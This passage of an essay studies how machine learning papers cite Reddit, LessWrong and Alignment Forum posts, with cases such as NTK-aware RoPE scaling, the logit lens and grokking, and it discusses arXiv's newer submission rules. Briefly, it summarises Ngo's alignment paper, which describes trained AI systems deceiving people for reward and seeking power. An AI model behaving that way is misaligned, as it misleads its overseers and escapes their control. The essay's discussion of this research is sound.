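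*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) later supported the reasoning about neighbouring tokens by proving that dividing a pair's speed by *s* multiplies the shortest distance the pair can resolve by *s*.

### From Reddit to ICLR

Two months after the post, Meta released Code Llama, a family of models for programming. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023), in *Code Llama*, raised the base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and fine-tuned the models on sequences of 16,384 tokens. The models could then handle inputs of up to 100,000 tokens. The researchers write in a footnote that the user "bloc97" proposed the same approach "concurrently to our work". The footnote includes a shortened Reddit link, but the reference list has no entry for the post, so a program that searches only reference lists would miss this credit.

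*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) describes Code Llama as using NTK-aware scaling, a method from Reddit. The Code Llama paper (Rozière and colleagues) uses the word "concurrently", which suggests that Meta had the idea independently. The operation is the same either way, but Code Llama is evidence that a large company adopted the Reddit method only if *YaRN*'s account is correct.

Bowen Peng and his colleagues had a stake in the matter, because Peng is bloc97. An early version of the paper printed their Reddit and GitHub usernames below their names. It identified Jeffrey Quesnelle as emozilla, who had posted a related method on the same board. ICLR accepted the paper for its 2024 conference.

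The paper gives the derivation that the post left out. Peng chose the new base so that the slowest pair would slow down by a factor of *s* and the fastest would not change. The paper also reports several weaknesses:

- The formula doesn't extend the window by the full factor *s*, so users have to set *s* higher than the extension they want.
- Users usually have to find the best base by trial and error, which makes fine-tuning more expensive.
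- After fine-tuning, the method does worse than position interpolation, contrary to what the post predicted.

The prediction about fine-tuning may have been judged too harshly, because another Meta paper reached a different result. *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023) trained models on a further 80 billion tokens and compared position interpolation with a larger base, which it calls "adjusted base frequency". The larger base worked best overall and was the only variant that could still retrieve the first sentence of a text at the full length of 32,768 tokens. The disagreement could come from the amount of training, since Peng and colleagues fine-tuned for only 400 steps, or from the choice of base.

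YaRN leaves the fastest pairs unchanged, fully interpolates the slowest and blends the two in between. It also adjusts how sharply the model focuses its attention. Peng had already published the part about the pairs in a GitHub pull request, under the name "NTK-by-parts". On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a LLaMA model with a window 16 times longer scored 25.9 with position interpolation, 27.7 with the Reddit method, 32.7 with NTK-by-parts and 30.0 with YaRN. The unmodified model scored 35.7. YaRN predicted long texts better than the other methods, but on MMLU it scored lower than the informally published NTK-by-parts.

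Most of what the paper added to the Reddit post did not depend on ICLR's reviewers, since the early version already contained the derivation and the warning about fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues evidently found these problems while developing the method and writing it up properly, which they could also have done for a long blog post.

### How papers credit bloc97

Papers can treat a username much like a surname. *Nomic Embed* (2024), which describes a model for searching text, writes that "bloc97 (2023) first proposed" the scaling, though it gets the method backwards and has the high frequencies change most. It also gives kaiokendev equal credit with Meta's researchers for position interpolation. Other papers are less consistent about who wrote the post:

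- *Mamba Modulation* (2025) lists bloc97 as the author and gives the month and the full Reddit address.
- *DCIS* (2024) and *LongRoPE2* (2025) give the author as "LocalLLaMA", which is the name of the board.
- *Jet-Long* (2026) labels its entries for bloc97's and emozilla's posts "Reddit post on r/LocalLLaMA".
- *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) credits "Bloc97", with a capital letter, alongside YaRN and one other paper.

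Naming the board as the author is like naming arXiv as the author of a preprint. It omits who had the idea and could split the post's citations between several records in an academic index. Even a reference that correctly names bloc97 probably won't count toward Bowen Peng's citation total unless someone links the two names by hand.

Many recent papers cite both the post and YaRN. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) uses YaRN, which it credits to Peng and colleagues, and credits bloc97 with two earlier steps. Wu and colleagues, *Jet-Long* and *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) also cite both. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how models retrieve information from their input, cites the Reddit posts and the pull request.

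Other papers do not cite Reddit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a single reference for NTK-aware scaling, emozilla's method and YaRN. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), a survey in Chinese, says that NTK-aware scaling came from the open-source community and had no peer-reviewed paper at first, but cites only YaRN for it. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports raising a language model's base from 10,000 to 1,000,000, as in Code Llama, and credits the approach to Meta's paper on adjusted base frequency.

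These examples show that some authors keep citing a pseudonymous post when a reviewed paper by the same person is available. But they can't establish what share of papers credit the post, because a paper that names "bloc97" is much easier to find than one that uses the formula without naming anyone.

The YaRN paper is more useful to readers than the Reddit post because it has the formula, its derivation and its known problems, so authors who cite only the paper don't necessarily distrust Reddit. Peng's co-authors also encouraged citing the paper instead. EleutherAI, a research group that worked on YaRN, says in an explanatory blog post that the method began "as a reddit post" but ends the blog post with a BibTeX entry for the arXiv paper.

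NTK-aware scaling is good evidence that machine learning authors will cite a useful idea even if it was posted on a discussion board under a pseudonym. It is weaker evidence about alignment posts because, like Muon, it came with code that anyone could test, and it solved a problem that many developers had that summer. An argument about how a future AI system might behave usually can't be tested this way, so readers have to rely more on the author's reputation or their own judgement of the reasoning.

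### What a thread can support

Papers cite emozilla's Reddit thread for two different purposes. NTK-aware scaling changes the rotation speeds even when a text is short enough for the original window, which can make the model slightly worse on short texts. emozilla suggested choosing *s* according to the current length *l* and the original window *L*:

*s* = max(1, *l*/*L*)

Short texts then get the original speeds, and the adjustment grows as the text gets longer. In YaRN, Peng and colleagues cite the thread to establish priority, saying that this method "first appeared in public as a reddit post". *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) instead credits the method to the YaRN section containing that sentence, so its readers would have to look up YaRN to learn that the idea came from Reddit.

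*How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) cites the thread for a practical rule, which its researchers used as a starting point before drawing conclusions from their own experiments. For extending a Llama 3 model to 64,000 tokens, emozilla's rule gave a base of about 4 million. The researchers also tested larger values and got better results with 8 million. For 512,000 tokens, the rule gave 64 million and they chose 128 million.

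*Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) still used the same rule, raising the base from 1 million to 4 million for a window four times longer. The paper credits the rule to "Dynamic-NTK", the name of emozilla's method, although the formula is bloc97's.

Threads on X, Bluesky and similar sites can serve these purposes as well. A researcher might also cite one as the first report of strange behaviour in a model, or to quote a well-known person's opinion. It is unclear how often machine learning papers do this.

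The damage from a deleted post depends on what the paper cited it for:

- **A method** can survive well, because later papers usually restate it. YaRN has everything needed to use bloc97's formula, though not the original graph or the comments.
- **A priority claim** needs the date and the author's name. When someone deletes a Reddit account, the posts can stay online without the username.
- **A quotation** becomes impossible to check unless somebody saved the post, and its context is lost too.
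- **A report of a model's behaviour** may be the hardest to replace. If the company has since changed or withdrawn the model, nobody can repeat the test, and any replies pointing out a mistake may have disappeared as well.

Copies of posts help, but they can be incomplete. Someone reposted the text of bloc97's Reddit announcement on Lemmy, a network of similar sites, but the text doesn't identify its author because Reddit displays usernames separately. An archived copy of the whole page, with its date, username and replies, is much better evidence than pasted text or a screenshot.

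### Attention without citation

Social media can also affect citations without appearing in any reference list. If a researcher finds an arXiv paper through a post on X and cites the paper, the citation does not show that the post led them to it. Citation counts for threads are therefore a poor measure of social media's influence on machine learning.

Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*, tried to measure this influence. They looked for X accounts with a large audience that regularly shared new arXiv papers and didn't focus on promoting their owners' work. Only the accounts of AK and Aran Komatsuzaki qualified. Weissburg and colleagues collected more than 8,000 papers that the two had shared between December 2018 and October 2023. Half of the posts appeared within a day of the paper's release on arXiv.

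They then tried to pair each shared paper with a similar one that neither account had shared. Both papers in a pair had the same year and venue, and were in the same broad bands for the number of authors and the authors' previous citations. Among the candidates that met these criteria, software chose the paper with the closest title and abstract. About three-quarters of the shared papers had a suitable match.

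| Account | Matched papers | Median citations, shared | Median citations, controls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AK | 6,890 | 24 | 14 | 1.7 |
| Komatsuzaki | 955 | 31 | 12 | 2.6 |

Weissburg and colleagues summarise this as two to three times as many citations, which slightly overstates the figure for AK. The two sets of papers overlap, since AK also shared 65% of the papers Komatsuzaki shared.

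The two influencers may just be good at spotting papers that people would cite anyway. Weissburg and colleagues found no significant difference in peer review scores between shared papers and controls, but they had scores for only 939 of 7,222 pairs. Review scores are also a poor measure of some things that attract citations, such as useful software, a popular new model, or promotion by a paper's own authors. The study didn't match papers by their authors' employers, so a paper from a famous company could be paired with one from a little-known university.

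Weissburg and colleagues tried to correct for such hidden differences by using review scores as a comparison outcome. Their estimate of the effect of sharing is

(*Y*₁ − *N*₁) − (*Y*₀ − *N*₀)

where *Y* is the share of papers with many citations, *N* is the share with high review scores, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for shared papers and controls. Suppose that 60% of shared papers and 45% of controls had many citations, while 52% and 49% had high scores. The raw difference of 15 percentage points would fall to 12. In the real data, the uncorrected effect was 19 points for reaching the top half by citations and 9 points for reaching the top tenth. The corrected effects were smaller but still clearly above zero.

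This correction works only if the hidden differences affect citations and review scores equally. Excitement about a paper probably affects citations more, which would leave the corrected figure too high. But the correction could also remove part of the real effect, because many posts appeared before peer review had finished, and a reviewer who saw one might have given the paper a higher score.

A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems. An influencer could list papers worth sharing and toss a coin to decide which to post. Weissburg and colleagues mention two randomised trials from other fields that found no significant effect on citations. Those trials don't rule out an effect in machine learning, where researchers use X heavily and the two accounts have unusually large audiences.

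If sharing increases citations, blogs and forum posts are harder to compare. A blogger with many followers on X could get more citations than an equally good forum author with few, even if readers trusted both sites equally.

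## Alignment forum posts and their arXiv versions

In August 2020, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist posted *interpreting GPT* on LessWrong. The post introduced the logit lens, which shows what a language model would predict if its calculation stopped partway through. Like bloc97's Reddit post, it offered a simple technique and code that anyone could run. Nostalgebraist didn't follow it with a paper, so papers that credit the technique have to cite LessWrong. Other forum authors have also put their work on arXiv, so papers can cite either version.

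### The logit lens

The largest version of GPT-2 represents each token as a list of 1,600 numbers, which 48 layers modify in turn. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a matrix *W* to get a score, called a logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this final step to the list *h* at an earlier layer:

logits = *W* · norm(*h*)

Anthropic's Jacobian lens uses the same formula, including the norm step, with an extra matrix in front of *h*.

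nostalgebraist tried the lens on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After the words "model with 175", the middle layers favoured "million". The final layers settled on a comma, although the real text continues with "billion". Very early layers sometimes produced nonsense, but by the middle of the network the model's eventual answer was usually among its top candidates. The lens also showed that the layers almost never resemble the input. GPT-2 seemed to convert each token into a guess about the next one almost immediately, and then to refine the guess.

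Two readers questioned the evidence for that last point. nostalgebraist had measured how far each layer was from the final output using the KL divergence, which isn't a true distance, so a big drop after the first layer didn't prove that the input had vanished. The readers suggested also comparing each layer with the input. nostalgebraist added a section with the new plots, in which the change after the first layer was much smaller and some rare words stayed fairly prominent for many layers. The post thanks both readers by username.

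In 2021, nostalgebraist tested more models and found that the simple lens worked badly on GPT-Neo. Nora Belrose and colleagues confirmed the problem on other models in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). Their alternative, the tuned lens, applies a small trained correction at each layer before *W*. They credit nostalgebraist with both the original method and the discovery that it fails on GPT-Neo.

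Some papers still cite the original logit lens post, even though a formal paper on the tuned lens offers a better-tested method. *LoRA-Drop* (2026), a paper on making language models generate text faster, cites the post, the tuned lens paper and two other papers that build on the idea. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) calls the logit lens "widely used" and credits it to nostalgebraist. Following a 2024 LessWrong post by Joseph Bloom and Johnny Lin, it applies the lens to the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate parts. It treats the 20 tokens that score highest for a feature as a faithful explanation of what the feature does.

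That is more confidence than nostalgebraist expressed, who warned in the original post that the lens shows only some of what is going on inside the model. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the technique to non-experts, adds that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the lens shows a correlation and can't establish what causes the model's output. It cites nostalgebraist for both the technique and one of its limitations.

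The references to the post differ mainly in how they describe the venue. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) and *From Stories to Features* (2026) name LessWrong and give the year and a link. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) names LessWrong but has no link, so a study that extracted web addresses would miss it. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) gives a link but doesn't name the site, although the next entry in its reference list, a Distill article, has a journal name and a DOI. *LoRA-Drop* doesn't name the site either, but gives the month of publication and an access date.

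*Agentic Large Language Models* mentions nostalgebraist's post only in a footnote, as a "blog post", without naming the author. A chapter that Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, wrote for students credits "an anonymous blog post". The author actually uses a pseudonym, so readers can look up nostalgebraist's other writing.

Authors who post under their own names can get a fuller reference. *From Stories to Features* also cites a 2025 LessWrong post in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders. The reference lists all eight authors, much as it would for a paper.

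### When the platform becomes the author

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, cite a post for the distinction between outer and inner alignment and give its author as "Alignment Forum", although the name "Richard_Ngo" appears directly under the post's title. In the post, *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, compares three ways of drawing the distinction. In one of them, inner misalignment means that a trained system competently does something undesirable that its reward function would score badly, and outer misalignment means that the reward function favours the undesirable behaviour.

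The same reference list gives Google Research, McKinsey and the Brookings Institution as authors of pages on their own websites, and the journal *Frontiers in Human Dynamics* as the author of one of its own articles. This suggests a habit of putting the site's name in the author field rather than a low opinion of forums in particular. The habit wasn't consistent, as an article on the blogging site Medium is listed under its author's name.

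The mistake matters more for a forum than for a company. A company often presents itself as the author, as OpenAI did when it announced ChatGPT, and is responsible for the content. The Alignment Forum's team didn't write Ngo's post and doesn't necessarily agree with it. Readers of the reference can't tell that the author worked at a leading AI company, or connect the post with Ngo's other work on the subject. If many papers did this, posts by different people, and of very different quality, would all be credited to "Alignment Forum".

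Some of these errors probably occur because people don't know what kind of source a forum post is. A student writing a dissertation on AI and law asked LessWrong users how to justify citing the site. One reply recommended classifying each post separately, because some are like unreviewed academic papers and others are more like textbook chapters or news. The student, or another user in the discussion, decided to cite LessWrong as a blog, which is an option in the reference manager Zotero. That option at least prompts the user for an author.

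### Four posts that became papers

The best-known pairs of forum posts and papers include one on Goodhart's law, two on experiments with neural networks and one on the risks of advanced AI. The table gives the date of each forum post and of its first arXiv version.

| Subject | Forum post | First arXiv version |
|---|---|---|
| Variants of Goodhart's law | December 2017 | March 2018 |
| Grokking | August 2022 | January 2023 |
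| Activation addition | May 2023 | August 2023 |
| The alignment problem in deep learning | August 2022 | August 2022 |

**Goodhart's law** is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Scott Garrabrant's LessWrong post divided it into four variants:

- Regressional: choosing the option with the highest score also selects for luck.
- Extremal: the link between the measure and the goal breaks down at unusual values.
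- Causal: the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure does nothing for the goal.
- Adversarial: other people manipulate the measure for their own ends.

David Manheim, who had written about the subject on another blog, disagreed with parts of the post and pushed to turn it into a paper. He and Garrabrant published *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, which added diagrams and new material on the disputed points. Manheim estimated that the two of them and the people who helped with editing spent about 100 hours in total on the extra work.

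Manheim reported in 2022 that the paper had 7 citations in its first year and 50 more since. This shows that a paper based on a forum post can find an academic audience, but there is no comparable figure for the post, so it is unclear how many citations the paper gained by being on arXiv. Manheim also reported that two other papers adapted from alignment work, both posted in 2021, had no citations yet on Google. They were newer and less technical, and one had begun as an Alignment Forum post. Authors who use the four variants usually cite the paper, which lists Manheim first, although Garrabrant wrote the original classification.

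**Grokking** is what happens when a neural network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns to answer new ones. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum studied a small network that had learned to add two numbers, *a* and *b*, modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. They found that the network represented the numbers as angles. Its score for a possible answer *c* was roughly a sum of terms of the form

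cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

for a few whole numbers *k*. Every term reaches its maximum when *c* is the right answer.

Nanda first printed the post to a PDF and submitted it to arXiv, which rejected it. Nanda then paid someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, but arXiv rejected that version too, without explanation. According to another researcher, the arXiv moderator Tom Dietterich had liked the content, so formatting may well have been the reason for the first rejection, though it is a less convincing explanation for the second.

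In January 2023, Nanda, Lieberum and three new co-authors released *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, which appeared on arXiv and at ICLR that year. The paper kept the analysis of the clock-like method but gave more prominence to two measurements. One is the network's error using only the important values of *k*, and the other is its error with those values removed. Together they show that the method forms gradually, well before the network's performance on new examples jumps.

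Later researchers have generally cited the ICLR paper. For example, *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), which finds that some networks learn a different method, credits the clock method to "Nanda et al." Citing the paper is reasonable because it has more complete evidence and ICLR had reviewed it. As a result, though, reference lists rarely show that the work existed only as a post for months.

**Activation addition** changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it. Alex Turner and colleagues described the method in a LessWrong post about GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and recorded its internal activity at one layer each time. They then added the difference, multiplied by a constant *c*, to the activity *h* that another prompt produced at that layer:

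*h*′ = *h* + *c*(*h*₊ − *h*₋)

With a suitable constant, a sentence that began hatefully could continue affectionately. Within about a day of the post's publication, a commenter linked to an argument for putting such work on arXiv. The researchers put theirs there three months later, with added tests on other models. They have since changed the paper's title from *Activation Addition* to *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* and added comparisons with other methods of making text more positive or less toxic.

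A well-known successor, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, appeared at an ACL conference in 2024 and cites the arXiv paper. Turner is an author of both papers, so this citation isn't independent evidence of what other researchers prefer. The arXiv paper's title has changed, which makes its citations harder to count because they appear under both titles as well as the title of the post.

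Ngo's report *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* appeared on several forums in August 2022, and an arXiv version with the same title followed within weeks. Ngo writes in the EA Forum version that earlier arguments for the danger of advanced AI were mostly abstract. The report instead follows an imagined system through three phases of training and describes how undesirable goals might develop in each.

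Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann later joined as co-authors, and ICLR accepted a much-revised version for its 2024 conference. That version puts less weight on the sequence of phases and more on three behaviours: deceiving people to get a higher reward, learning goals that carry over to new situations, and seeking power to achieve those goals. It also connects these behaviours to published machine learning results.

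Later papers usually cite the arXiv or ICLR version, but citations can refer to quite different texts. "Ngo, 2022" may refer to the original argument about phases, while "Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024" refers to the ICLR version. An author discussing the original argument has good reason to cite the forum post.

In all four cases the paper contains more than the post, except perhaps in the first arXiv version of Ngo's report. None of these pairs shows how researchers cite a post and paper that have identical text.

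### The case for putting posts on arXiv

Jan Brauner, an alignment researcher, argued on the forums in August 2022 for putting work on arXiv, mainly because it would be easier to find there. An arXiv paper appears in Google Scholar, reaches people through newsletters and recommendation services, and has a visible citation count. Brauner thought that citations would lead to more citations, because readers take more interest in a paper that others have cited.

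Brauner also claimed that citing an arXiv paper gives a machine learning paper more credibility than citing a LessWrong or Alignment Forum post. This suggests that authors treat forum posts as less credible sources, but it is Brauner's impression, given without data. With less confidence, Brauner suggested that an arXiv paper also protects an author from someone who builds slightly on a post and takes credit for the whole idea.

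A former research consultant who had written evidence summaries for governments and companies supported the point about searching, saying they had almost always excluded anything that Google Scholar and publication databases didn't list. Another commenter saw little benefit to arXiv versions beyond status, since web searches on AI safety topics already returned forum posts first and a web page is easier to read than a PDF. Both could be right, because they had in mind readers who search in different ways.

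Brauner estimated that submitting a post to arXiv could take less than an hour if it already looked like a paper. Most posts don't, and the best-documented conversion took much longer. Manheim and Issa Rice adapted Rice's post about why some researchers study the theoretical foundations of AI agents. Rice thought the post had taken less than 20 hours to write, but logged 89 hours converting it. Manheim spent another 20 to 60 hours.

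Much of the 89 hours went into new explanations, figures and citations, which Manheim thought had improved the work, unlike making the style sound more scholarly and struggling with LaTeX margins. So only part of the time was spent purely on moving to a different venue, although an author who was happy with the original post might see all of it that way.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, strongly favoured putting the best posts on arXiv, but suggested that a piece probably didn't belong there unless it had taken more than 300 hours. Manheim thought even the Goodhart post would have fallen well short of that, counting only the hours spent on the post itself. Hendrycks also recommended following a conference's template and warned against exporting posts automatically.

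Experiences with arXiv's moderators varied. One mathematician had 28 papers there and had encountered no problems. arXiv had also accepted one of Manheim's papers, which he later considered "poorly researched garbage". Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might inform AI safety, had a long series of posts professionally converted to a PDF, but arXiv rejected it without giving a reason. Byrnes suspected the informal tone, single-column format or unusual mix of subjects, and put it on OSF, another repository. These accounts come from people who happened to comment, but they make it hard to treat acceptance by arXiv as a reliable sign of quality.

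### Writing for machine learning researchers

Alignment researchers outside universities had told David Krueger, a machine learning professor, that they already talked to everyone they wanted to reach. Krueger replied in March 2023 that they were missing people they had never met, some of whom had valuable expertise, and that machine learning researchers were becoming much more interested in AI risk. Krueger also suggested that if nobody had the time or motivation to write papers, perhaps funders should require work that outsiders could easily follow.

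More cynically, Krueger suggested that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because people who want to work on the subject have to come and talk to them. Several readers found this implausible, since anyone can read the forums for free. They believed the researchers' stated reason, which was that publishing takes time. Krueger denied accusing anyone of avoiding competition deliberately and said that incentives can affect people without their noticing.

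Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, describes a similar time pressure in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. He says someone who expects human-level AI within two years might feel that "we can't be standing around writing." Even an arXiv paper could seem slow to that person, and a conference paper much slower.

Krueger's readers disagreed about whether posts or papers are easier to understand. One thought forum posts were obviously more readable. Another, a machine learning researcher with an academic background, found LessWrong posts harder to read despite a long-standing dislike of academic style. The researcher had heard the same from colleagues who didn't specialise in safety.

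Another reader had shown forum posts to people in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and thought there was probably a reason for that. Others said the post wasn't connected closely enough to code or mathematics for them to judge it. These were reactions to the author's reputation and to the writing, so moving the same text to arXiv wouldn't necessarily have changed them.

Byrnes, the most persistent critic, argued that writing a conference paper can halve the work a researcher gets done, and that aiming for conferences can change which questions people choose to study. Byrnes thought specialists should mostly write for other specialists, as climate scientists do, and that their best ideas would reach others anyway. Byrnes's own work was about neuroscience and wouldn't have suited a machine learning conference. Byrnes had published no peer-reviewed papers on it but had reached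 a good number of neuroscientists by contacting them directly.

Manheim thought Byrnes was unusually good at this and that most people would find it harder than publishing. Manheim also worried that forum authors can mistake their work for progress when a reviewer would quickly show that somebody had already done it. Byrnes had some support, though, from a similar discussion on the EA Forum, where a participant thought that only a very small minority of posts there or on LessWrong would fit straightforwardly into an existing scientific field. This poor fit is also part of the case for the new alignment journal.

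arXiv is the obvious compromise, as Manheim and others pointed out. It needs no conference reviewers, accepts longer papers and still gives the work a citable form. But it works as a compromise only if arXiv will take the paper.

### arXiv's newer rules

Since then, arXiv has become harder to use, mainly because people now write so many papers with AI. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as in September 2024. These submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators.

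The first obstacle for new authors is endorsement. Until January 2026, an email address from a university or research institution was usually enough. Now a first-time author generally needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field before submitting. There are exceptions for people who have already co-authored arXiv papers. In mathematics, according to the *Math Endorsement* page, someone is endorsed automatically if they have both an institutional address and a claim to a co-author's paper.

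An endorser has to check that a paper is appropriate for the subject and that its author knows the basics, but not that the paper is correct. Independent alignment researchers often know somebody who qualifies as an endorser, and people discussing Brauner's post offered to endorse strangers. The rule is probably a bigger problem for someone who has posted on LessWrong under a pseudonym and has no contacts in the field.

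On October 1, 2026, arXiv also limited how often people can submit. According to Avasthi (2026), each person can make two submissions per calendar month and have three active at a time, and rejected papers count. Two failed attempts like Nanda's could use up a month's allowance. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to the person who submits, not to every author, so a large team can take turns.

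Few forum authors write more than two papers a month, but the limit rules out an idea that several of Brauner's readers liked, which was for one person or organisation to find the best forum posts, convert them and submit them on the authors' behalf. A single account could now submit at most 24 posts a year. Authors could still submit the converted papers themselves, which would keep most of the savings.

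arXiv has also introduced a penalty for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, Dietterich describes a one-year ban, after which the author's papers need acceptance at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before arXiv will take them. Examples of the evidence include a chatbot's offer to make further changes, left in the text. An author who uses AI to turn a post into a paper would have to read the result carefully.

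The rule on position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new research, matters most for alignment forums. On October 31, 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would consider position papers and literature reviews only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. arXiv described this as stricter enforcement of an existing policy and complained, in a statement quoted by 404 Media, that AI had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write". The Decoder reports that authors must include proof of acceptance. Research papers on the social effects of technology are exempt.

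The rule shouldn't affect posts like those on grokking and activation addition, which report experiments. The Goodhart paper is harder to classify, because it offers new distinctions but reports no experiments. Many alignment posts are clearly arguments about what future systems might do. arXiv was most useful as an alternative to peer review for these posts, but they now need peer review before arXiv will accept them. The Alignment Journal has an exception for types of paper that repositories won't accept, and ICML has a separate track for position papers, but authors have to wait for a decision from either.

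Ngo's paper was on arXiv for more than 16 months before ICLR accepted it. If the current rule had applied then and moderators had treated the paper as a position paper, other researchers would have had only the forum post to cite during that time.

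## Do forum posts face a special discount?

Jan Brauner argued for putting alignment posts on arXiv partly because he believed that citing arXiv gives a machine learning paper more credibility than citing a forum. Forum posts face a special discount if authors also trust a personal blog more than a forum post with the same content. A low citation rate can't establish this, because it could also result from poor indexing, speculative subject matter, unknown authors or later arXiv versions. These explanations imply different citation patterns, so the documented cases help to separate them.

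### Rival explanations

If poor indexing explains the discount, forum posts with a Google Scholar record should be cited as often as indexed blogs, and blogs without citation tags should be cited as rarely as forum posts. Researchers who already know a post should also cite it readily. NTK-aware scaling fits this last prediction, because many papers cite the Reddit post although Google Scholar is unlikely to list it. It also shows that a source can be cited often without being indexed if enough people are discussing it. The LessWrong user who copied posts to PhilPapers, which Google Scholar covers, saw no increase in citations, which is weak evidence against indexing as the main cause.

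Xie, Shen and Wang (2021), in *Is preprint the future of science?*, found that papers with a preprint had five times more citations than their counterparts without one, and reached readers 14 months earlier on average. This is a correlation, and authors may be more likely to post their stronger papers, so putting a forum post on arXiv might not increase its citations nearly as much.

Subject matter is a more promising explanation. Alignment forums carry a lot of argument about systems that don't exist yet, which most machine learning papers have no reason to cite. If subject matter explains the gap, methods posts should be cited more than conceptual posts on any site. Muon appeared on a personal blog and the logit lens on LessWrong, and papers cite both for techniques that anyone can run. Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is an exception, since DeepMind cited it even though it contains no method,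 but Sutton was already famous. Some conceptual forum posts get cited too, such as Ngo's post on outer and inner misalignment.

If authorship matters most, pseudonymous and unaffiliated writers should do badly everywhere, while a well-known researcher should do equally well on a forum and a blog. The first prediction clearly fails for bloc97 and nostalgebraist, but both supplied code, so they don't show how an unknown author without code would do.

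Experiments on peer review suggest that an author's affiliation can affect how a paper is judged, even when reviewers can read the full paper. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* describes a trial at a leading computer science conference, where 500 papers each had two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Reviewers who saw the names were more likely to accept papers from top-ranked universities. This bias may be weaker in citation, because an author who needs a technique has a stronger reason than a reviewer to overlook where it came from.

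The forum cases fit well with the idea that papers cite an arXiv version instead of a post when one exists. Papers cite the logit lens post, which has no arXiv version, but usually cite the arXiv version of the grokking post. This replacement isn't peculiar to forums, since it also happened to Lindsey's article on Anthropic's website. Nor is it automatic, since papers still cite bloc97's Reddit post. Some distrust of forum posts could still be involved, because nobody knows how many authors chose the arXiv version for its better evidence and how many chose it to please a reviewer.

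The reputation of the surrounding community is harder to treat as a rival explanation. A reader who thinks less of a post because it is on LessWrong is applying a credibility discount, whatever the reason. Community reputation is a separate explanation only if readers distrust the people who post there wherever they publish, including on their own blogs and arXiv.

Some academics dislike the community around LessWrong. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic AI safety researcher, complained on Twitter that alignment researchers there had misunderstood his work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a mathematical framework in which a machine learns a person's goals. He guessed that at least four in five professionally trained researchers would have a similar experience. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the site had over 100 posts and at least 500 comments on the framework,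 and that Hadfield-Menell hadn't explained his view of it there. The dispute shows that some researchers avoid the forum, but neither man was discussing citations. Researchers who study how language models work internally cite LessWrong posts alongside conference papers, so any discount may be larger among people outside alignment research.

### A gap without a discount

An invented example shows how far subject matter alone could go. Suppose that papers cite methods posts in 60% of the cases where they use them and conceptual posts in 20%, whether the post is on a blog or a forum. Suppose also that papers use every post equally often, and that the two venues differ only in what people publish there:

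| | Blog | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Share of methods posts | 75% | 25% |
| Share of conceptual posts | 25% | 75% |
| Overall citation rate | 50% | 30% |

The blog's rate is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, and the forum's is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. The raw gap is 20 percentage points, but there is no discount at all, because authors treat each type of post identically in both places. More generally, if *m* is a venue's share of methods posts and *c* is the citation rate for each type, the gap due to the mix is

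(*m*(blog) − *m*(forum)) × (*c*(methods) − *c*(conceptual))

or 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 in the example.

The mix of post types can also hide a real discount. Suppose the citation rate is 50% for methods posts and 10% for conceptual posts on forums, compared with 60% and 20% on blogs. If three-quarters of the forum posts but only half of the blog posts are methods posts, both venues have an overall rate of 40%. Comparing posts of the same type avoids both errors, but nobody seems to have sorted alignment posts and technical blogs this way and counted how often papers use them.

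### What researchers say they trust

In *On the Use of Grey Literature*, Kamei, Wiese and colleagues (2020) surveyed people who attended Brazil's largest software conference in 2019. Of the 250 people they invited, 76 answered. Of the 53 respondents who had used grey literature, 27 avoided citing it in papers and other scientific documents. One wrote that "the community belittles such references". Another respondent, who had never used grey literature, believed that academia accepts only peer-reviewed references.

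This is fairly direct evidence that some authors use informal sources but leave them uncited because of what they expect reviewers to think. But their caution applied to grey literature in general. Kamei and colleagues asked people which sources they used, but not which they would rather cite. Community websites such as Stack Overflow and Quora were mentioned by 16 people, and blogs by 15.

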